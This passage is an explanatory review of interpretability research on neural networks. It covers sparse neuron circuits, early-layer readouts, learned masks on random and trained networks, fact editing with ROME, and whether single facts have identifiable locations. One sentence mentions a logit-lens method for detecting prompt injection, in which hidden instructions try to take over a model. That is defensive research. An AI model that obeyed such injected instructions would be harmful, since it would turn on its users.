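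Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with 98% probability. The team searched for a small set of neurons that could reproduce this prediction with every other neuron set to zero. A set of 11 neurons gave 96% of the full model's probability, and removing them cut the probability to a fifth. Removing 11 random neurons had almost no effect.

The search was repeated on 15 more prompts. With up to 50 neurons allowed, it found circuits that reached 95% of the target word's original probability for 15 of the 16 prompts, and the median number of neurons needed was 12. Removal was less decisive, since removing a 20-neuron circuit for each prompt cut the target word's probability at least fivefold for only 11 of the 16.

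| Next word | Neurons needed to reach 95% | Probability with only 20 neurons | Probability with those 20 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| mirror | 3 | 100% | 63% |
| eat | 11 | 101% | 14% |
| chase | 13 | 111% | 34% |
| table | 19 | 97% | 1% |
| door | 49 | 91% | 71% |

The last two columns are percentages of the full model's probability. Three neurons are enough to produce "mirror", but other neurons can also produce it. For "table", removing a circuit of only four neurons cuts the probability more than fivefold. Reproducing the prediction takes 19, so many neurons have to work together. The 111% for "chase" means the neurons outside the circuit suppress the word on balance.

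Running only twelve of the 40,960 neurons is less remarkable than it sounds, because a ten-token prompt can activate at most 400 of them, with eight active per layer for each token. The rest were already at zero. The team also chose each circuit for the prompt it was tested on, so the result doesn't show that these neurons contain the model's knowledge of hunger or mirrors.

A circuit can also fail in isolation because the search chose its neurons poorly. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) tested circuits of neurons in an image classifier, averaging scores over a range of circuit sizes. The neurons found by a standard gradient-based search recovered only 23% of the score alone, and removing them destroyed 95%. Random neurons recovered 25% alone, and removing them destroyed 81%, so these results don't establish that the chosen neurons were necessary but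 not sufficient. Improving the search and correcting its noisy gradients raised the isolated score to 61%.

### When stopping early gives better answers

Part of a network can also be more accurate than the whole. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 labelled examples of a classification task and then a new item to classify. In the misleading version, all the labels were wrong in a consistent way. For example, every positive film review might be labelled "negative" and every negative one "positive". Across 14 datasets, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J averaged 65.5% accuracy after correct examples and 37.4% after misleading ones.

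The team then read an answer from the running sum after each layer by applying the model's final normalisation and output matrix to it. This technique, called the logit lens, is equivalent to setting the outputs of all later layers to zero. In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and misleading examples. The two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on nearly every dataset, and accuracy with misleading examples then declined. Stopping after layer 16 gave 47.7% accuracy with misleading examples, about ten points higher than the full model, and 64.0% with correct ones.

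Late attention heads caused most of the decline. Switching off only the heads after layer 16 gave 47.6%, compared with 38.0% for switching off only the MLP blocks. Halawi and colleagues identified five heads that copy the labels of similar earlier examples. Removing these heads narrowed the gap between correct and misleading examples by 38.9% on average. They had picked the heads using a separate toy dataset, so the heads' role carries over between tasks.

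The benefit of stopping early was smaller in some models. GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, improved only from 45.2% to 46.1%. But in Llama 2 7B, stopping at layer 19 beat the full model on all 14 datasets.

Halawi and colleagues' results support the claim that the early layers contain information about the right answer which the late layers override. This is weaker than their original conjecture, that the model knows the right answer and imitates the wrong one. Even when stopped early, GPT-J was 16 points less accurate after misleading examples than after correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, the full model increasingly chose the particular wrong label that the examples implied, so it was not simply confused. If the task were to continue the pattern, the late layers would be helping.

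Halawi and colleagues report that Belrose and colleagues (2023) trained a small translator for each layer to convert its running sum into a form the output matrix can use. Belrose and colleagues saw the same decline in other models and built on the idea to detect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a text are meant to take over a model.

Gupta and colleagues applied the logit lens to indirect-object prompts, which contain nothing misleading. In the four smaller Pythia models, the right name's lead still peaked in a middle layer and then fell, while in the two largest it was greatest at the output. An early readout can therefore favour the right answer more strongly than the output does just because later suppression hasn't happened yet. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers produce candidate answers that the next layer may discard, but they didn't test this directly.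 If so, an answer that appears briefly in a middle layer may be one of several candidates. Halawi and colleagues' result is harder to explain this way, because it concerns accuracy over many questions.

### Inputs unlike any in training

Any failure of a restricted network may have occurred because the remaining parts received inputs unlike any in training, even if the missing part held nothing they needed. Li and Janson count this as spoofing. Rushing and Nanda point out that switching off a component can produce internal activations that no real input could. They at first assumed that models repair themselves on purpose, but became more cautious after discovering the effect of rescaling.

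Ahmad and colleagues' scale shows how a replacement value that seems neutral can mislead. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false counterpart, so the midpoint is 2. Setting the neuron to zero does more than delete its signal, because zero is at λ = −2, further in the "false" direction than the false statement itself. An average over many statements can also be far from the midpoint for a particular pair, especially if the neuron's two values are close together.

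Stopping early largely avoids this problem, because every layer before the cutoff receives its usual input and only the final normalisation and output matrix receive an unfamiliar sum. For other removals, Rushing and Nanda recommend not replacing the removed output with zeros, holding the normalisation fixed, or changing individual connections instead of whole components.

Another check is to disturb the network by the same amount without removing the same information. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) does this in an image model, using disturbances that match a removed block's output in size and position but are unrelated to what the block computed. How much the rest of the network compensated depended on the block's content and not on the size of the disturbance, so strange inputs alone would not explain the result.

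A general breakdown also doesn't easily explain a change to another sensible answer, such as the return to correct arithmetic in Ye and colleagues' off-by-one experiment. Korznikov and colleagues saw a similar change when they forced a neuron associated with hunger to a strongly negative value. "Eat" became much less likely and other verbs, such as "spin" and "wonder", became more likely, so the model still predicted a verb. But neurons in this model can't normally have negative values, so the experiment tested the effect of reversing the hunger signal, which may differ from the effect of removing it.

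## Can the search for a sub-network create the ability it finds?

Ordinary training uses gradient descent to adjust a network's weights until its answers fit a set of labelled examples. A search for a mask can use the same method and examples, but it switches weights on and off instead of changing their values. The resulting sub-network may therefore do a task well because the search created the ability, even if the original network lacked it.

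Suppose a task requires the output 0.4x for an input x, and a network has four parallel connections from input to output with random weights of 0.9, −0.5, 0.3 and −0.8. With all four on, the output is −0.1x, which has the wrong sign. With only the first two on, it is 0.4x. Nobody trained these weights for the task, but two of the 16 possible subsets give the right sum. A network with millions of connections has vastly more subsets to search.

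### Masks on untrained networks

*Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) argues that masking is, in one sense, a kind of training. Its evidence comes from pruning, which deletes weights from a network to make it smaller. The pruned networks worked better when the deleted weights were set to zero than when they were held at their random starting values. This is probably because training had already been moving most of those weights towards zero, so setting them to zero moved them further in the same direction.

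They then tried masks on networks with random weights. One network had to recognise handwritten digits, where guessing is right 10% of the time. The team trained a copy of it and built a mask that kept only the weights that were large after training and had the same sign as before. Applying this mask to the untrained original gave 79.3% accuracy. Next they froze the random weights and learned a mask by gradient descent, which raised accuracy to 95.3%. Scaling up the remaining weights in each layer to make up for the missing ones raised it to 97.8%, about the same as ordinary training. On small colour photographs, the masks did nearly as well as training.

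| Untrained network | Mask from a trained copy | Learned mask | Learned mask with rescaling | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 79.3% | 95.3% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| Photographs, 2 convolutional layers | 22.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| Photographs, 4 convolutional layers | 23.7% | 65.4% | 71.7% | 75.4% |
| Photographs, 6 convolutional layers | 24.0% | 65.3% | 76.3% | 78.3% |

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, did the same on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. They gave every weight a score and kept the 30% of weights with the highest scores in each layer. Gradient descent changed only the scores, so all the weights, including those in the last layer, kept their random values. In a large network called Wide ResNet-50, this search found a sub-network of 20.6 million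 weights that classified 73.3% of the photographs correctly. A fully trained ResNet-34, which is about the same size as the sub-network, also reaches 73.3%. The search achieved this result with random weights that had the same size throughout a layer and differed only in sign. With weights drawn from a bell curve, it reached 67.95%.

Ramanujan and colleagues explain this by counting sub-networks. If each one has a tiny probability q of being good, and there are S of them, the chance that none is good is roughly (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero as S grows. The number of possible sub-networks is largest when the mask keeps half the weights, and on the small photographs the best results came from keeping between 30% and 70%. Accuracy also rose when they widened the networks while keeping the size of the sub-network fixed, so the benefit came from having more weights to choose from.

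A search can also choose between two fixed random values for each connection, instead of between a weight and zero. *Slot Machines* (2021) reaches 97.0% on the digits only by making these choices. So a high score from a mask over individual weights can't show on its own that a network had the ability before the search.

### Teaching a trained network new tasks

Interpretability researchers usually apply masks to trained networks, and learning a mask can give these networks new abilities too. In *Piggyback*, Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik (2018) started with VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. For each new task, they froze the network's weights, learned a mask over them, and trained a new final layer to produce the new labels. They compared this with training only the final layer and with retraining the whole network.

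| New task | Final layer only | Mask and final layer | Whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 63.5% | 79.0% | 78.7% |
| Car models | 45.3% | 88.1% | 87.5% |
| Flower species | 80.0% | 92.8% | 92.7% |
| Painters of artworks | 50.5% | 70.1% | 70.2% |
| Hand-drawn sketches | 41.5% | 77.3% | 76.5% |

The masks did about as well as full retraining, and the mask for flowers switched off only 4.5% of the weights. ImageNet's labels are for objects and animals, so training on them had not taught VGG-16 who painted what. That information came from the examples used to fit the mask and the final layer.

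The trained weights still helped a great deal. With a different network, ResNet-50, masks reached 71.3% on the painters with ImageNet-trained weights and 35.3% with random ones. But on the sketches, a mask over random weights reached 56.3%, more than the 50.9% from training only a final layer on top of the ImageNet weights.

### Explanations found in random models

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures. They had deliberately not corrected for running many statistical tests at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability needs a similar check, in which researchers run their whole method on a network that can't contain the mechanism they are looking for.

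The paper's own experiments use probes. On every layer of the language model BERT, a probe for whether a film review is positive did much better than guessing, but not significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The paper also reports that when Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively for explanations in toy networks, they found them in random networks too.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found the same problem in language models with a method that learns a function instead of a mask. The function rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of variables. The researcher swaps one variable between two prompts, converts the list back into activations, and checks whether the answer changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. With a flexible enough function, the predictions were right 100% of the time on the indirect-object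 task, even in randomly initialised models that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues also prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, such a function can match any network to any algorithm.

However, the function needed for a perfect match became simpler as the models were trained more. This suggests that we can tell whether the search found an ability or created it by limiting how much the search itself can contribute.

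### A trained BERT and its reset copies

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, defend learned masks along these lines. They used masks to look for three skills in BERT. Part-of-speech tagging labels each word with its type, such as noun or verb. Dependency parsing links each word to the word it depends on and labels the relation, for example "dog" as the subject of "barked". Named entity recognition picks out names of people, places and organisations. Their standard mask switches whole neurons on or off.

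They repeated the search on two altered copies of BERT. One kept its trained word embeddings but had random weights in the encoder, the stack of 12 layers above them. The other had random weights everywhere. If searching for a mask could create the ability, the search should do almost as well on these copies. For comparison, they also trained all the weights of each version in the ordinary way.

| Task and method | Trained BERT | Encoder reset | Everything reset |
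|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, mask | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| Tagging, all weights trained | 95.69 | 86.47 | 84.42 |
| Parsing, mask | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| Parsing, all weights trained | 89.93 | 79.10 | 74.48 |
| Names, mask | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |
| Names, all weights trained | 93.68 | 81.80 | 70.08 |

The parsing result is good evidence for Cao and colleagues' position. With the encoder reset to random weights, the mask's score fell by more than 32 points, to 54.31. Ordinary training brought a network with a random encoder to 79.10, so such a network can learn to parse fairly well. Training a neuron mask therefore teaches a network much less than training its weights does, and most of the mask's success on the trained model depended on what BERT had already learned.

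Tagging is a much weaker demonstration, because resetting the encoder lowered the mask's score by less than six points. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so the trained embeddings already contain most of the answer and leave too little for the encoder to add. Even training every weight of the copy with the reset encoder gave only 86.47, slightly below the mask's score. Parsing, by contrast, depends on how the words of a sentence relate to each other, which the embeddings of single words can't show.

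The masks also compared well with an ordinary probe, a small classifier on top of BERT. On parsing, the probe scored 76.65 with the trained model and 54.09 with the encoder reset to random weights. The mask scored about ten points higher than the probe on the trained model and almost the same on the random one.

Comparing the model with a reset copy doesn't settle the question, because resetting removes everything else useful the model has learned along with the ability being tested. In the ResNet-50 experiment by Mallya and colleagues, masks for recognising painters did 36 points better on trained weights than on random ones, a larger gap than BERT's on parsing, even though ImageNet training had not taught the network to name painters. A large gap therefore shows that training left something useful for the task, but the search may still have built the ability from it. The painter masks could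 switch individual weights, which gave the search far more freedom than BERT's neuron masks did.

### The information budget of a mask

A mask with b entries selects one of 2^b sub-networks, so it can carry at most b bits of information from the examples used to train it. Cao and colleagues used this limit to measure how much a mask could learn by itself. They counted 72 matrices in BERT's encoder, each 768 by 768, and let one mask entry control a whole matrix, a neuron (one column), a single weight, or something in between.

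| One entry controls | Calculation | Budget in bits | Bits per training sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole matrix | 72 | 72 | 0.006 |
| A neuron | 72 × 768 | 55,296 | 4.4 |
| A weight | 72 × 768 × 768 | 42,467,328 | about 3,400 |

The last column divides the budget by the 12,541 sentences in the training set for tagging and parsing. If there were 16 possible tags, recording one word's tag would take 4 bits, so a 72-bit mask could record the tags of 18 words. A mask over individual weights could record the tags of more than ten million words. The budget is an upper limit, which gradient descent won't reach in practice.

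A coarse mask is also less able to create a new computation, because it can't select individual weights. In the example at the start of this section, getting 0.4x required keeping some of the four weights and dropping others. A mask that can only switch all four together can't do this. It can only keep or discard the computation that training built from them.

With only 72 bits, the masks still scored well on tagging and parsing, whereas the small classifier lost much of its accuracy at around 20,000 bits. This is strong evidence that BERT was not learning the tasks through the masks. However, the 72 bits don't include the classification layer that Cao and colleagues also trained on top of BERT. For 16 tags, that layer would need about 12,300 weights to convert BERT's 768 output numbers into tag scores, and each weight can store several bits. The parsing layer is more elaborate because it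 has to score pairs of words. BERT has no built-in way to output a parse, so an added layer has to be trained to produce the labels. The comparison with reset copies partly accounts for this, because those copies also got a newly trained classification layer.

The number of bits a mask can hold helps explain why masks gave untrained image networks so much ability. The digit network of Zhou and colleagues had about 266,000 weights, so its mask could hold about 266,000 bits, one for each weight. The labels of its 55,000 training images carried about 3.3 bits each, or roughly 183,000 bits in total, so the mask had room for all of them. The masked network also worked on new images, so the mask did more than memorise the labels.

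A mask that selects a small sub-network can still carry a lot of information. One that keeps only 1% of BERT's 42.5 million weights can carry about 3.4 million bits, because there are so many ways to choose that 1%. This is about 60 times as much as a mask over neurons can carry when it keeps half of them.

Selecting most of the circuits in earlier sections takes far fewer bits. Choosing which of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads to keep takes at most 144 bits, and choosing 68 of its 32,000 connections, as ACDC did for the date task, takes about 700. Those searches also usually try to match the full model's output instead of outside labels. They can still identify the wrong components, but they have little capacity to add an ability the model lacked. The risk of adding one is greatest when the mask covers individual weights and is trained on labels, and the resulting sub-network succeeds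 at something the full model gets wrong.

### A sub-network that generalises better than its model

In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) studied compositional generalisation, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar words and structures. They trained small transformers from scratch to translate English into Japanese or into logical formulas. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". The new sentences attached such phrases to indirect objects ("gave the girl in the room a hat") or to subjects ("The friend in the room broke a cup").

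They then split the new sentences into two parts and, for each new pattern, trained a mask on one part and tested it on the other.

| Task and new pattern | Full model | Sub-network |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, indirect objects | 47.0% | 91.4% |
| Logical formulas, indirect objects | 55.3% | 91.2% |
| Translation, subjects | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| Logical formulas, subjects | 0.1% | 12.4% |

The model may have learned to handle the new patterns, and other weights may have interfered, much as late layers can override a better answer from earlier ones. But the mask was also trained on many examples, with correct answers, of the same pattern it was tested on. The mask Kumon and Yanaka describe had an entry for each weight and kept roughly 50–70% of the weights in most layers, close to the proportion that allows the most possible sub-networks. They cite the work on BERT as evidence that a mask learns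 little by itself, but the reset comparison in that work used neuron masks, which have far fewer entries relative to the size of the network.

The low score for subjects in logical formulas shows that training the masks couldn't create just any ability. It could still have produced the other improvements, since some abilities may be easier to create this way. The translation model's rise from 0.0% to 57.0% is especially hard to interpret, because the full model showed no sign of the ability.

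When they erased information about sentence structure from the sub-networks, accuracy usually fell almost to zero. Erasing only the information about phrases attached to indirect objects did less damage, so their main conclusion was that the model had partly learned a shortcut that doesn't follow the rules of grammar. But training the mask on the new sentences could have created some of that shortcut.

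### Separating finding from teaching

Repeating the search on reset models would show how much a mask can achieve without any training of the weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a statistical test. If B reset models go through the same search and r of them score at least as high as the trained one, then

p = (1 + r) / (B + 1)

If all 20 reset models score lower, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. Researchers can also reset one block at a time or use partly trained models. Kumon and Yanaka searched for sub-networks at different stages of training. For translation with indirect objects, the sub-networks kept improving throughout training while the full model improved only slightly. The mask therefore relied on something that training had added, but that could have been better material for building the ability rather than the ability itself.

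The random-label check for probes also works for masks, and it tests more directly how much ability training a mask can add. A researcher could keep the trained model and train a mask to predict arbitrary tags. The model can't have learned these tags beforehand, so any success must come from the mask and the classification layer. If the score is almost as high as on the real task, the real score is little evidence that the model already had the ability. Repeating the search with one mask entry per neuron or attention head would then show whether the result holds when there are fewer entries to learn.

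Testing on held-out examples is also necessary, but new sentences of the same pattern show only that the mask hasn't memorised its training sentences. A mask that learned the pattern during training would pass too. A stricter test would hold out the whole pattern. Researchers could train the mask on sentences in which "in the room" describes a direct or indirect object, then test the sub-network only on sentences in which it describes the subject. If the sub-network succeeded where the full model fails, the mask could not have learned that pattern from its training examples.

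## Are single facts stored in identifiable parts of a language model?

A single fact is a good test case for the storage claim because it is small and researchers can ask a model for it in many ways. They usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (France, capital, Paris).

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for single facts in BERT's 36,864 MLP neurons. They gave the model sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and used integrated gradients to estimate each neuron's effect on the probability of "Dublin". They kept only the neurons that scored highly on most differently worded prompts for the same fact, to exclude neurons that respond to a particular wording.

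The method found an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. Setting their activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31.17%. Zeroing neurons chosen only for being highly active lowered the probability by just 1.47%.

These neurons clearly affect the answer, but the numbers are weaker evidence that they store the fact than they seem. The team adjusted the filter until it kept an average of two to five neurons per fact, so the figure of "about four neurons per fact" largely reflects that choice. A 29% cut leaves most of the answer's probability in place, lowering 0.80, for example, to 0.57. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for facts with different relations, so some of the neurons may respond to capitals in general and not to Dublin.

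Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by editing these neurons' output weights, subtracting the old answer's embedding and adding eight times the new answer's. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, while the same edit to random neurons never worked. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) disputes that such experiments reveal stored knowledge, because the same kind of editing can also change a model's grammatical choices.

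### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. This is the noise experiment that Li and Janson later repeated with other replacement values. The model normally continues "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject, "The Space Needle", then restored the running sum at one layer and one token to its normal value. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored numbers carried information about the answer.

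Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the running sum at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

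They tested this by editing a single MLP block. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the block's second matrix W as a table that turns a key k, standing for the subject, into a value, standing for what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first finds a value v that makes the model answer "Paris", then changes the matrix to

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

where Λ is the list of numbers that makes Ŵk equal v exactly. C records which keys are common in Wikipedia text, so that the edit disturbs those keys as little as possible. On a standard benchmark, 99.8% of ROME's edits succeeded on the edited question. This seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where the model keeps its facts.

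### Editing works in the wrong place too

If tracing identifies the layer that stores a fact, edits to that fact should work best at that layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J. ROME and a related method normally edit layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many of the facts in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Editing layer 6 still worked 99% of the time on average. At that layer, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13).

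Hase and colleagues then measured how well they could predict an edit's success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average success rate was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which might have left little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much more to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

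Their explanation is that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". An edit at one layer can override information that other layers add to the running sum. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. Tracing may therefore be right about where information about Seattle appears during a normal run, but a successful edit doesn't confirm it, because the edit shows only that this layer can make the model say "Paris".

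### Removing a dozen facts

Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, looked for weights that a model needs for a chosen set of facts and for nothing else. They trained a mask over the weights in the upper half of GPT-2's layers, with three goals for the network that remains after removal:

- Suppression: its predictions on the chosen facts should be close to uniform over the whole vocabulary.
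- Maintenance: its predictions on other facts and on ordinary text should match the original model's.
- Sparsity: the mask should remove as few weights as possible.

The facts were simple, such as "A house is a building", and came from the dictionary database WordNet in seven sets of 11 to 19 facts. The team measured perplexity, which is high when the model gives the right word a low probability. A perplexity of 100 means the right word typically has a probability of about 1 in 100. The table shows the averages for GPT-2 small.

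| What the team removed | Chosen facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 162.4 | 73.2 | 37.7 |
| 1.4% of weights, learned mask | 753.3 | 73.0 | 38.2 |
| 1.4% of weights, at random | 186.7 | 87.8 | 39.9 |
| 4.7% of neurons, learned mask | 878.3 | 95.4 | 41.8 |
| 4.7% of neurons, at random | 186.2 | 81.5 | 46.0 |

The weight mask met all three goals. Its effect also held for 20 wordings of the facts that were not used in training. The neuron mask suppressed the chosen facts too, but it damaged other facts more than removing random neurons did, probably because each neuron takes part in many computations.

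These sub-networks are small only relative to the model. The mask could remove any of about 42.5 million weights in the upper half of GPT-2 small, so 1.4% is roughly 600,000 weights for fewer than 20 facts. The model also predicted the facts poorly before the mask was applied, since a perplexity of 162 corresponds to a probability of about 0.6%. As with other masks over single weights, the search may have found a way to spoil these answers without finding where the facts are stored.

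The best evidence against a single location comes from repeating the search. When Bayazit and colleagues trained new masks for the same facts from different random starting points, the sub-networks had a Jaccard index of 3–4%, compared with just under 1% for two random sets of this size. Removing three of these sub-networks together raised perplexity on the chosen facts by 1,984, compared with 379 for removing one. Much of the ability to produce the facts must therefore have survived each single removal. Removing only the weights common to all three raised perplexity by just 8.

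Bayazit and colleagues also checked whether a model could relearn the facts. They removed a sub-network for facts needed in a multiple-choice quiz, then trained what was left on other questions from the quiz. Accuracy on the questions that needed the facts was 14.4 percentage points lower than with nothing removed when they trained only a new output layer, but only 3.6 points lower when they retrained the whole network. Either retraining the whole network rebuilt most of the ability, or the model still had other ways to reach the facts.

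### Learning a fact in one format

A database stores one record of France's capital and uses it for every query about that fact, however the query is phrased. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested whether language models work this way. They asked for the same fact in six formats. Depending on the format, the model had to continue "The capital city of France is", fill in a blank, answer an open question, choose Paris from four cities, pick which of two cities is not the capital, or judge whether a statement is true.

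Their first experiment followed 230 facts through 105 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, from early training to the finished assistant. If all formats use one record, a model that has learned the fact in one format should have it in every other format it can handle. Elhelo and colleagues write this as

E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, other formats), E(t))

where E(f, t) is the point in training at which the model first reliably gives fact f in format t, E(f, other formats) is the earliest point at which it gives f in any other format, and E(t) is the point at which it can handle format t for at least a quarter of the facts. For example, suppose the model first completes the sentence about France at step 80,000 and becomes competent at multiple choice at step 99,000. It should then choose Paris by step 99,000.

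The fact failed to appear in the new format by the expected step in 47.9% of the 1,031 cases that could test this prediction. The figure for a model with 32 billion parameters was 50.3%.

This doesn't yet rule out a single record. A model with only a vague idea that Paris is the capital of France might pick it out of four options but fail to produce it unprompted. The results partly fit this explanation. Of the facts the model first learned through either multiple-choice format, only 3–42% appeared on time in the other formats, excluding true-or-false statements. For facts it first learned by producing the answer, the range was 40–90%. But many of those facts were late too, sometimes even in a format that only required recognising the answer, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the results.

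Elhelo and colleagues also tested whether the log-probability of the right answer is the sum of one number for the fact and one for the format. It isn't, because 23% of the variation in the finished model depends on the particular combination of fact and format. Difficulty could also produce some of this effect, because a well-known fact may already score near the maximum in an easy format and have little room to rise.

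### A mask for one fact in one format

In their second experiment, Elhelo and colleagues looked for the components that a model needs for one fact in one format, such as the open question "What is the capital city of France?" They used four fully trained models, OLMo-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 9 and 27 billion. They adapted Bayazit and colleagues' method, but their masks switch whole neurons and attention heads on or off. They chose each mask to minimise the sum of four losses.

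| Loss | What the experimenter does | What the loss rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Sets the chosen components to zero | The probability of "Paris" falls to 0 |
| Sufficiency | Replaces "France" with a placeholder such as "x", then restores the chosen components' original outputs | "Paris" returns to its original probability |
| Specificity | Does the same for other capitals in this format, and for France in other formats | Removal does no harm there, and restoration does not bring back the answer |
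| Sparsity | Counts the chosen components | The mask chooses as few as possible |

The first three losses are squared differences. Suppose "Paris" normally has a probability of 0.9. If removing the chosen components leaves it at 0.2, the necessity loss is 0.2², or 0.04. If restoring them after hiding "France" gives 0.8, the sufficiency loss is (0.8 − 0.9)², or 0.01. If removing them also lowers the probability of choosing Paris in the multiple-choice version from 0.9 to 0.6, the specificity loss rises by 0.3², or 0.09, more than the other two losses combined. The search therefore strongly penalizes components that both formats use.

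For a multiple-choice question with four cities as options, the necessity loss pushes the probability of the correct city toward 0.25 instead of 0, and another term moves the remaining probability onto the three wrong cities. The damaged model should then guess among the cities but still be able to answer in this format.

Elhelo and colleagues trained each mask on five wordings per format and tested it on two others. They used only facts that the model recalled reliably in every format, and added questions that combine two facts, such as asking for the capital of the country where a landmark is. In their main example, they tested OLMo-2-7B on the official languages of 22 countries. Removing a mask's components lowered accuracy on the targeted fact and format by 29–89%, depending on the format. Accuracy changed by at most 8% for the same fact in other formats and for other facts in the same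 format. Restoring the components after hiding the country's name recovered 69–102% of the lost accuracy.

The other models and relations gave similar results. In tests of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model on capitals and official languages, removing the components lowered accuracy on the target by 10–93% and changed it elsewhere by at most 2%. Restoring them recovered 49–100% of the accuracy on the target and usually little elsewhere, but restoring the components for filling in a blank about an official language also recovered 45% of the accuracy on open questions.

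Some formats were harder to separate. True-or-false statements and questions that require choosing the wrong answer generally had the smallest drops. Elhelo and colleagues combine the effects into a score that is 0 if removal destroys the target and affects nothing else. The score averaged 0.21 for formats that require recognising an answer and 0.11 for those that require producing one.

### Recovery through step-by-step reasoning

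Elhelo and colleagues then let the damaged models reason in up to 200 tokens of text before answering. For the question of which country a landmark is in, removing the components for the format in use lowered the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's accuracy by 20–72% when it answered directly, but by only 12–30% when it reasoned first. Removing the components for whichever other format did the most damage lowered accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers, but by 11–31% for answers after reasoning.

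A likely explanation is that reasoning changes the format. A model that can't choose the right country from a list may still write a sentence about the landmark, then match that sentence to the list. It would then depend on the components it needs to complete sentences. But a longer text also gives any damage more chances to cause an error, which could account for part of the extra loss after reasoning. The recovery shows that removing the mask's components had not erased the fact from the model, so deleting a fact in one format may leave it available in another.

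### What separate masks can't rule out

The masks show that separable components exist for one fact in one format, but they don't rule out other components that also hold the fact, or overlap between the components used for different formats. Elhelo and colleagues say that they haven't established how many sets of components encode each fact, and that other parameters may contribute to it.

A small example shows why the losses can't settle this. Suppose neuron S is active whenever a prompt mentions France. When S is active, neuron Q makes the model answer "Paris" to open questions, and neuron M makes it more likely to choose "Paris" in multiple-choice questions. Removing Q ruins only the open-question answer, and restoring Q brings that answer back, so Q alone satisfies all four losses. Removing S would ruin the answers in both formats, so the specificity loss keeps S out of the mask for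 either format, even though both depend on it.

Elhelo and colleagues address a version of this objection, in which one store holds the fact and each format has its own components for reading it. If so, removing a format's reading components should harm every fact in that format, and removing the store should harm the fact in every format. Removing the chosen components did neither, so they must depend on both the fact and the format. Elhelo and colleagues argue that components this specific already encode which fact they are used for. That is reasonable for Q, which writes "Paris", but S would still be a shared part of the route to the answer, and the search would never choose it.

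For the main results, the team had also required the masks for a fact to share no components. When they dropped this rule, the masks still overlapped very little, with a Jaccard index of 0.05 for neurons, compared with 0.004 for random sets from the same layers. But the specificity loss still discouraged overlap. It would help to know how much two masks for the same fact in the same format overlap. In Bayazit and colleagues' experiments, repeated searches for the same facts gave overlaps of 3–4% for weight masks and 34–44% for neuron masks. An overlap of 5% between formats would be good evidence of separate components if repeated searches with Elhelo and colleagues' method overlapped by a third or more, but it would be no evidence about formats if those searches also overlapped by only 5%.

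Elhelo and colleagues also reply that the masks aren't just a product of a powerful search, because they work on new wordings and were tested against facts that played no part in training. But the search might still separate almost any two groups of questions. One could test this by splitting the wordings of a single format into two arbitrary groups and training a mask to ruin the answer for one group but not the other. If this worked as well as separating open questions from multiple choice, the separation by format would be weak evidence about how the model stores facts.

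### Neurons for single entities

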